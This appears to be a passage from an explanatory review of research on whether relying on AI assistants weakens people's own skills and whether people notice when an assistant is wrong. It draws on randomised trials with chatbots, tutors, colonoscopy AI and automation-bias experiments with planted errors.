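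6. Should an assistant ever hold back help for the user's own good? Liu and colleagues admire the mentor who sometimes says no. But Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person, and an adult who wants her contract read by Friday has not asked for a mentor.

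## Whether people do worse alone after being helped

The most direct way to find out whether people do worse alone after being helped is to randomly give some of them an assistant, then test everyone without it. Several teams have done this, but most used short tasks and people who were still learning, so there is less evidence about people with established skills and periods longer than a term.

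### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to sums with three steps. One group had a chatbot in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and people's pay did not depend on their answers.

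The chatbot group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74%, but some of that 17-point gap probably comes from how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Someone with a chatbot could pass that test without knowing any fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

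The second experiment corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups (11.7% and 12.9%). The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something when the test began. The gap shrank to six points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, but the effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

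The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. For each question, people read two short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. Some people had the chatbot for the first five questions, and everyone answered the last three alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: chatbot group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: control group |
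|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people have stopped trying. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) reported this in its headline as AI eroding motivation. But the evidence on skipping is weaker than the evidence on solving. In the second experiment, the larger and better designed of the two on fractions, the difference in skipping was not significant (P = 0.24). It was significant in the first experiment, where the flawed exclusions could have affected it, and in the reading experiment, which was much smaller.

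### Lost practice or lost persistence?

Liu and colleagues think people may have given up sooner because they had come to expect instant answers from using the chatbot, which made unaided work feel harder. They add that people who have not worked alone may misjudge what they can do.

A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice. They had just done eleven or twelve fraction problems, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Many people in the chatbot group had only copied answers. The practice was directly useful on the test, because in both experiments the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one of the practice problems, and the second reused part of the same sum.

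Liu and colleagues also report that people who had used the chatbot for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on their own pretest. The final test was harder, since two of its three problems took two or three steps and each pretest problem took only one. The control group did about as well on the final test as on the pretest, so they had probably improved. The people who had used the chatbot for answers may have failed to improve rather than lost ability.

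Less practice could also explain some of the skipping, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip a problem that requires it. And skipping doesn't explain all of the lower scores. The researchers counted skipped problems as wrong, but in the second experiment the chatbot group's skip rate was only three points higher, while its solve rate was six points lower.

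The reading experiment is the best evidence that people persist less after being helped. Five questions are unlikely to make an adult a much better reader, yet the chatbot group skipped 8% of the test questions, compared with 1% in the control group. In this experiment, skips included answers given in under five seconds, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Practice may still have helped a little, since the questions followed a pattern that people could learn.

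A third group could separate the two explanations by spending the ten minutes on something unrelated before taking the test. If they did as badly as the chatbot group, lost practice would be enough to explain the lower scores. If the chatbot group did even worse, using the chatbot must have had some further effect. The lower scores are well established, but none of the three experiments had such a group, so the reason for them is still uncertain.

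If the job applicant has only lost practice, she has missed what one contract could have taught her, and she can make up for it by reading the next one herself. If she has become less willing to try, she may also give up sooner on problems that she never took to an assistant. Either effect might be brief. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

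### Answers and hints

At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) said they had mainly wanted answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, these results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless.

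That conclusion is unsafe because hint-seekers may already have been better at fractions than answer-seekers, or more willing to work at them. The people who ignored the chatbot probably differed from the control group in this way. They solved 89% of the test problems, more than the control group, although both groups had done the same unaided practice, so the chatbot could hardly have caused the difference. The three easy pretest problems were not enough to reveal such differences.

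A trial in a Turkish high school, described by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got hints. Nearly a thousand students took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practised on problems, then took an exam without AI. While practising, a control group had only the textbook and course notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to protect learning, chiefly by giving hints instead of the answer.

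Practice grades rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, which had used a textbook. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but students who had used it scored only about the same as the control group.

This is strong evidence that the form of the help matters, at least for teenagers learning mathematics. Its main weakness is that it covers only one school, one subject and six hours of sessions in total. The exam also tested material the students had just practised, so it did not measure what they remembered the following year.

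In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program do other work while it waits for something. Developers who had an AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards than those who didn't, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. They also saved little time, with median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, according to Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention*. That difference was not statistically significant.

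The measured effect is large, but with only 52 people, the true effect could be much smaller. How people used the assistant again seems to have mattered. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the finding that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. Like the hint-seekers, these developers chose their own approach, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap in scores.

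The AI group in this experiment failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had. That may not matter to a developer who will use Trio once, but it matters more to one who will later have to supervise an AI that writes Trio code, because she will need the skills on which the AI group did worse. Shen and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so their employer had no commercial reason to want this result.

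### Trials in which help improved later work

The largest trial on this question found a benefit. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Most classes were in applied and mathematical subjects, such as statistics, optimisation and forecasting. Instructors designed AI tools they thought would help their students, with technical support from the research team. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would get the tools at once and which would wait a term.

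Some of the instructors built coaching agents that questioned students about their reasoning, or tutors that set practice problems and gave feedback. Others had students interview simulated customers or managers. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their thinking before seeing the answer.

Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They compared each class with its earlier terms, then compared the changes between the two groups. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they analysed individual students and by 0.26 for whole classes. The larger figure would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile, but it is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59. Attendance, homework and similar measures of engagement did not change detectably.

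Li and colleagues say that their result contradicts earlier studies that found harm. It contradicts the claim that AI generally harms learning, but it is compatible with the Turkish result for GPT Base. (Hamsa Bastani is an author of both papers.) Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, and may have copied from them a good deal. The trial therefore shows that tools designed by instructors were better than what students had otherwise, but it does not show how either group would have done without AI. It also could not establish which of the many designs worked, and some of the gain could have come from practice on questions much like those in the exam.

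A smaller experiment from 2024 does include a group without help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports on 274 people who studied four areas of mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those given none improved by 1.85%. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains with ChatGPT's. The AI's explanations worked much like a good textbook, and learners could not hand the whole task over to the AI.

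Results are more mixed for professionals. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When the lawyers then did a task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no gain on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. So even where other studies report no overall effect, some people may be falling behind.

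The trials fit the conditional view better than the simple version of erosion. AI lowered unaided performance when it gave ready answers, did little harm when it gave hints, and sometimes improved performance when teachers built it into a course. People who use an ordinary assistant without a teacher may be more at risk, since most people in the experiment by Liu and colleagues used the chatbot mainly to get answers.

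### Mathematics before and after ChatGPT

Experiments must impose or at least offer a way of using AI. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics, to find out what happened when students could use AI as they liked. They could not see whether a student had used AI, so they looked for signs of its use.

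The method compares how long students spend on two kinds of problem. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because they must read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whereas it should have fallen on both kinds if they had become quicker or lazier for some general reason.

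The researchers express this as an equation for the average time spent on a topic in each quarter of a year, on a logarithmic scale:

log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT).

The topic effect allows for some topics being harder than others, and the quarter effect allows for changes across the whole platform. The term "word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, so β is the extra change per quarter for word problems. For college students β was −0.0284, which over eleven quarters multiplies the time by e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73, a fall of roughly 27%. The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. These figures are based on 3.2 million learning interactions.

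Many American colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take this assessment under supervision, and others take it at home. In a dataset of 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students' times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. There was no such change among supervised students. It is hard to think of a cause other than outside help that would speed students up only when they were unsupervised and only on problems they could copy.

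Faster answers don't necessarily mean that students learned less, so Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with extra questions that the placement system assigns at random, about one in every thirty. In supervised sessions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students would have answered correctly before, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 53% would now. In unsupervised sessions the odds rose by 85%, as expected if students were getting the answers from AI.

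The 25% figure is much less certain than the figures for time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to a fall of 44%. The students in the placement data are also not the ones whose study times the researchers analysed, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed their practice went on to fail. The fall could also have another cause. New students usually take the assessment once at home, practise on the platform, and then take it again. If AI inflates a student's first result, the platform may skip topics she doesn't know, and she would then do badly on them because she never studied them. That would still be a harm caused by AI, but not quite what the researchers mean by cognitive surrender on a large scale.

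Four of the five authors disclose that they work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth discloses having been an intern there. These ties would not obviously bias them towards finding that students learn less on ALEKS, but they recommend supervised tests and problems that resist AI, both of which ALEKS offers. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis, particularly the part about learning.

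### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of this research concerns learners, but Bainbridge's argument was about experts whose skill fades. The evidence closest to that argument comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). An undetected adenoma can turn into cancer, so the drop is serious if it means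 that doctors are missing adenomas in six more patients per hundred.

However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the decline. Sánchez points out that the patients may have been different, or that detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. There was no group of centres without AI to reveal such changes. Once the system was in use, the patients chosen for colonoscopy without it may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded.

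In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance. They followed 13 doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and six had done more than 1,000. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. (A polyp is any such growth, and many polyps are adenomas.)

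The inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. When the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the first and last phases. It did not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The AI helped these doctors while it was on, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it or become worse. The experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases, with no significant change between them.

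Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around anything suspicious may look less carefully when it is off, then recover the habit of looking carefully once she knows that no box will appear. This would fit with one eye-tracking study, which found that doctors' eyes move less when the AI is on. If this explanation is right, doctors become less vigilant only temporarily, but the problem would affect any hospital that uses AI for only some patients.

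There are other explanations for the Norwegian result. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The number of doctors, which matters most for the study's size, was also small, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study's central estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results therefore count against a lasting loss of that size, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

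### Brain recordings and a survey

Two studies from 2025 are better known than most of those above but provide weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. In the last session, which bears most directly on unaided ability, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had been writing alone could use it. Only 18 people took part in that session, so both groups were very small.

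The recordings are also hard to interpret. Less activity during writing may simply mean that ChatGPT was doing some of the work, and it does not show that the writer has become less capable. To show a loss of ability, researchers would need to find that people write worse essays afterwards, in a sample large enough for individual differences to average out.

Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on measures of critical thinking. Gerlich argues that cognitive offloading explains the connection. But a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, and people who dislike effortful thinking may be quicker to turn to AI. The survey is a good reason to run experiments, which now exist and should count for more.

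### Beyond a single term

Nobody has randomly assigned people to use or avoid AI for several years and then tested them alone. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse on a later test, so the effect can outlast the session. The trials with patent lawyers and university classes lasted for months. Longer studies observe people who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

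The observational results are mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after AI was introduced, and the doctors who were best at it continued to improve. However, three more years of experience could have hidden a loss. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still dealt with customers faster than they had before they ever used it. They may have learned from the assistant's suggestions, but here too the explanation may simply be more time in the job.

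Yao's own data cover 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe AI use, so he looked for users solving more problems at the first attempt and debugging less, a pattern that AI use might produce. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain in rating. He found no significant difference among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice. However, the pattern may not reflect AI use, because strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the shift in how people practised did not closely match the timing of any AI tool's release.

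Chess may be the most encouraging precedent. Yao reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Players who train against a computer still have to choose their own moves. Contests ban computers, so players also have a strong reason to make sure they can manage without one. Someone who uses an assistant for letters and contracts may go years without a comparable test.

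Companies that run AI assistants have records of tasks and outputs, but Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records don't show whether a user could now do the task herself. She may ask for fewer explanations because she has learned the subject, or because she has stopped trying to understand it. Fan proposes asking users for permission to link their records to separate tests of ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own work. Until someone does this over a long period, Fan argues, we cannot tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

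## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

Losing a skill would matter less to the applicant if she could still tell when her assistant was wrong. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, students often followed wrong instructions even though the gauges in front of them were accurate. In similar tests since then with chatbots, people have rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, but usually by a small margin. How much this harms them depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

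### What noticing is worth

Suppose the applicant asks her assistant a long series of questions about contracts, and it answers a share p of them correctly. She follows its right answers at a rate a and its wrong answers at a rate b. Otherwise she sets its answer aside and works the question out herself. Write s1 for her own accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and s0 for her accuracy on the ones it gets wrong. With advice, the share of questions she gets right is

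p[a + (1 − a)s1] + (1 − p)(1 − b)s0.

When the assistant is right (the p term), she succeeds either by following it or by reaching the same answer on her own. When it is wrong (the (1 − p) term), she has to reject its answer and then find the right one.

Let p = 0.9, a = 0.95, b = 0.8, s1 = 0.7 and s0 = 0.5. Alone, she would score 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the assistant alone would score 0.90. Together they score 0.9 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8965. This is much better than she would do alone but slightly worse than the assistant would, because she corrects its mistakes on 1% of all questions and goes wrong on 1.35% by ignoring it when it was right.

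If she followed only 40% of its wrong answers (b = 0.4), the pair would score 0.9165, more than either would alone. This requires discernment, meaning a gap between a and b. General scepticism would not help her. If she followed ten percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers, her score would fall by 2.2 points, a tenth of the 22-point difference between her accuracy and the assistant's. Being warier of every answer helps only people who are more accurate than the assistant. Perfectly appropriate reliance (a = 1, b = 0) would give 0.95. She cannot do better without learning more about contracts, because she can spot a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

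Discernment becomes less valuable as the assistant improves. The table keeps a, s1 and s0 at their earlier values and changes only the assistant's accuracy and b.

| Assistant's accuracy (p) | Person alone | Pair, b = 0.8 | Pair, b = 0.4 | Gain from lower b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | 0.680 | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.698 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.002 |

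With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, she does worse than the machine in both columns, because the few right answers she rejects outnumber the mistakes she catches. People in medicine are already asking whether this applies to doctors. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) lists reports of language models outperforming doctors at diagnosis and at choosing tests and treatments.

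Noticing errors can still matter, because an average counts every error equally and one missed clause could harm the applicant more than a hundred small mistakes. The other quantities may also change as p rises. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites a finding by Dell'Acqua that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve, which would raise b. And if people who stop practising lose skill, s1 and s0 will fall.

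### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave measured something close to a and b in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer, about 25 points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, about 14 points less.

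These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When people did consult it, they submitted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. This 13-point gap shows that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but only to some extent.

The figure of 79.8% probably overstates how far people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, so some people would have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Overall, though, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. The chatbot helped a little despite being wrong half the time, because the puzzles were so hard for people on their own.

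Confidence was a poor guide to errors. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A rating ten points higher did go with 22% better odds of being correct, but people who check only when they feel unsure would still miss many of the errors.

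### Hurry, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% with no time limit to 32.6% with one. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, far more than people solved alone with no limit, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Those with no limit solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

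Hurried people did not consult the chatbot more often, though Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. The experiment also gave no clear evidence that hurrying made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, time pressure increased the odds of what they call surrender, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost no effect to a tenfold increase.

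In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out straight away whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without money or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more, 92.2% against 87.6%. This is what better discernment looks like, as opposed to general distrust. If the applicant had these rates in the worked example, with the assistant right 90% of the time, her score would rise from about 0.877 to 0.900, roughly the level of the assistant alone. (The match is loose, since Shaw and Nave counted people as following whenever they submitted the chatbot's answer, even if they had worked it out themselves.)

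Trying harder improved people's performance in every condition, but wrong advice still made them much less accurate. People given money and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it gave them a wrong answer. This gap of about 19 points was larger than the gap of about 12 points among people given neither.

Shaw and Nave combined the money and the feedback, so nobody can tell which one helped. It may well have been the feedback, from which people learned within a puzzle or two that this chatbot was unreliable. The applicant gets no such feedback, so if her assistant is wrong about the twelve-month ban, she might not find out until a year later, if at all.

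### Who resisted

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on need for cognition, or on a two-minute test of reasoning ability, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition seem to have protected themselves largely by opening the chatbot less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. People who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people who had none, whether its answers were right or wrong.

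When people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classed 73.2% of cases as surrender because the person submitted that answer, and 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. In the rest, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. The data don't fully justify these labels, because people who thought a wrong answer over and found it convincing also count as having surrendered. To distinguish them from people who copied the answer without reading it, researchers would need to record what people did before they answered.

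### Losing "I don't know"

A person who cannot tell whether an answer is right can also say so. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people do this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and told people that they could decline to answer. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

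In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with saved answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. If the AI had only supplied guesses to people who would otherwise have given no answer, the number of correct answers could not have fallen. Some people must therefore have given a wrong answer when they already had the right one or would have reached it without AI.

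People were also much more confident with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of this gap could come from the people who declined and then rated their confidence very low. But even if all of them had put zero, the others' average without AI would have been only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues then gave some people ten cents for a correct answer, took away ten cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. Under those rules, answering pays only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, the money made no significant difference to how often people declined. With AI available, they declined 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out at a loss of about 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1.3 cents. The AI users' average confidence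 was 73.5, so answering was sensible given what they believed, but their beliefs about the answers were badly wrong.

In the next experiment, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. This raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8% with AI, and from 32% to 41% without it. People also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Incentives therefore helped by a similar number of points with and without AI, but most of the difference between the two groups remained. The last experiment displayed the model's answer automatically, as search engines now often do. People declined 1% of questions without money at stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% without AI. Whether people had asked for the advice seems to have made little difference.

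### Questions built to fail

When an adviser is usually right, an observer can't easily tell blind deference from good sense, because both lead people to follow the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues isolated deference by choosing questions on which following the advice was nearly always a mistake. Any drop in "I don't know" responses must then come from being given an answer, rather than from the answer's quality.

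For the same reason, the experiments do not estimate how much harm AI does in ordinary use. They set p in the formula close to zero, so accuracy with advice reduces to (1 − b)s0. Since s0 was 27.5% and accuracy with advice was 9.2%, b is about two thirds. If people followed right and wrong answers alike at that rate, they would still gain from any assistant that got more than 27.5% of the questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often answered five of the six questions correctly, though all three failed on the sixth. They also say it is unknown whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good.

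The participants may have had decent reasons to expect the model to be reliable. Most had presumably received correct facts from chatbots before, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the experiments show that people could not tell from its answers that it was wrong this time.

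In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro contrasts these results with research on human advisers, whose advice people usually blend with their own opinion. He describes what he saw with AI as "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The contrast may be real, but these experiments did not test it, because nobody received the same answers from a person. Also, people in much of the older research gave numerical answers, such as estimates, which they could move a third of the way towards an adviser's, but a choice between a red uniform and a white one allows no such partial adjustment.

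### Doctors and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested people on work they had trained for, rather than on puzzles or film trivia. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan, tested in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

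Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answers came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The flawed-advice group received errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

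These doctors were still misled by AI errors after a course on the weaknesses of AI. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every doctor in it had taken the course. The trial also compared flawed advice with good advice, and people who listen to an adviser at all will do better when the advice is right. Because the trial had no group without AI, it does not show that doctors do worse with AI than without it, even when half the recommendations contain errors.

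Another trial in Pakistan did include doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with training in AI completed the study. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The 42.6% is well below the 73.3% that Qazi and colleagues found with flawed advice, but this is weak evidence that flawed advice is better than none, because the doctors and possibly the cases were different. Testing that would have required a group without AI in Qazi and colleagues' own trial.

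Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals, since the system was a simulation and the researchers chose its error rate.

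Doctors in a real clinic may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments for doctors before they saw the patient. If the doctors had adopted those assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who did not receive them. But a classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and history-taking, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans showed no significant differences. This suggests that doctors with a patient in front of them do not copy a chatbot's assessment wholesale, although they may have reached the same conclusions anyway or ignored it. The trial did not include planted errors, so it leaves open how often doctors would notice a mistake.

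### Confidence and checking at work

Outside experiments, researchers mostly have to ask people what they do. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks, from writing code to preparing a leaflet for patients with diabetes. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves.

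People reported thinking critically in about 60% of the examples. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in themselves, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for these task-by-task judgements.

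Some people said they didn't check the AI's output because the task was trivial or because they trusted the AI with it. Others said they had no time, including a sales representative who could lose their job for missing a daily quota. Of the 319 people, 58 described difficulty in inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know enough about the subject, which is the impossible task that Bainbridge described. The most common reason for checking was fear of the consequences. One pharmacist double-checked a document because errors in it could have led to her suspension. This fits the experiments, in which people were more careful when mistakes had consequences for them.

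For most of the examples, people also said that AI had reduced the effort of thinking. The proportion ranged from 55% for evaluating work to 79% for understanding and organising information. This is worrying under only some interpretations. Lee and colleagues point out that there are at least four: people may do the same thinking with better support, hand some of it to the AI, think less overall, or mistake less work in general for less critical thinking.

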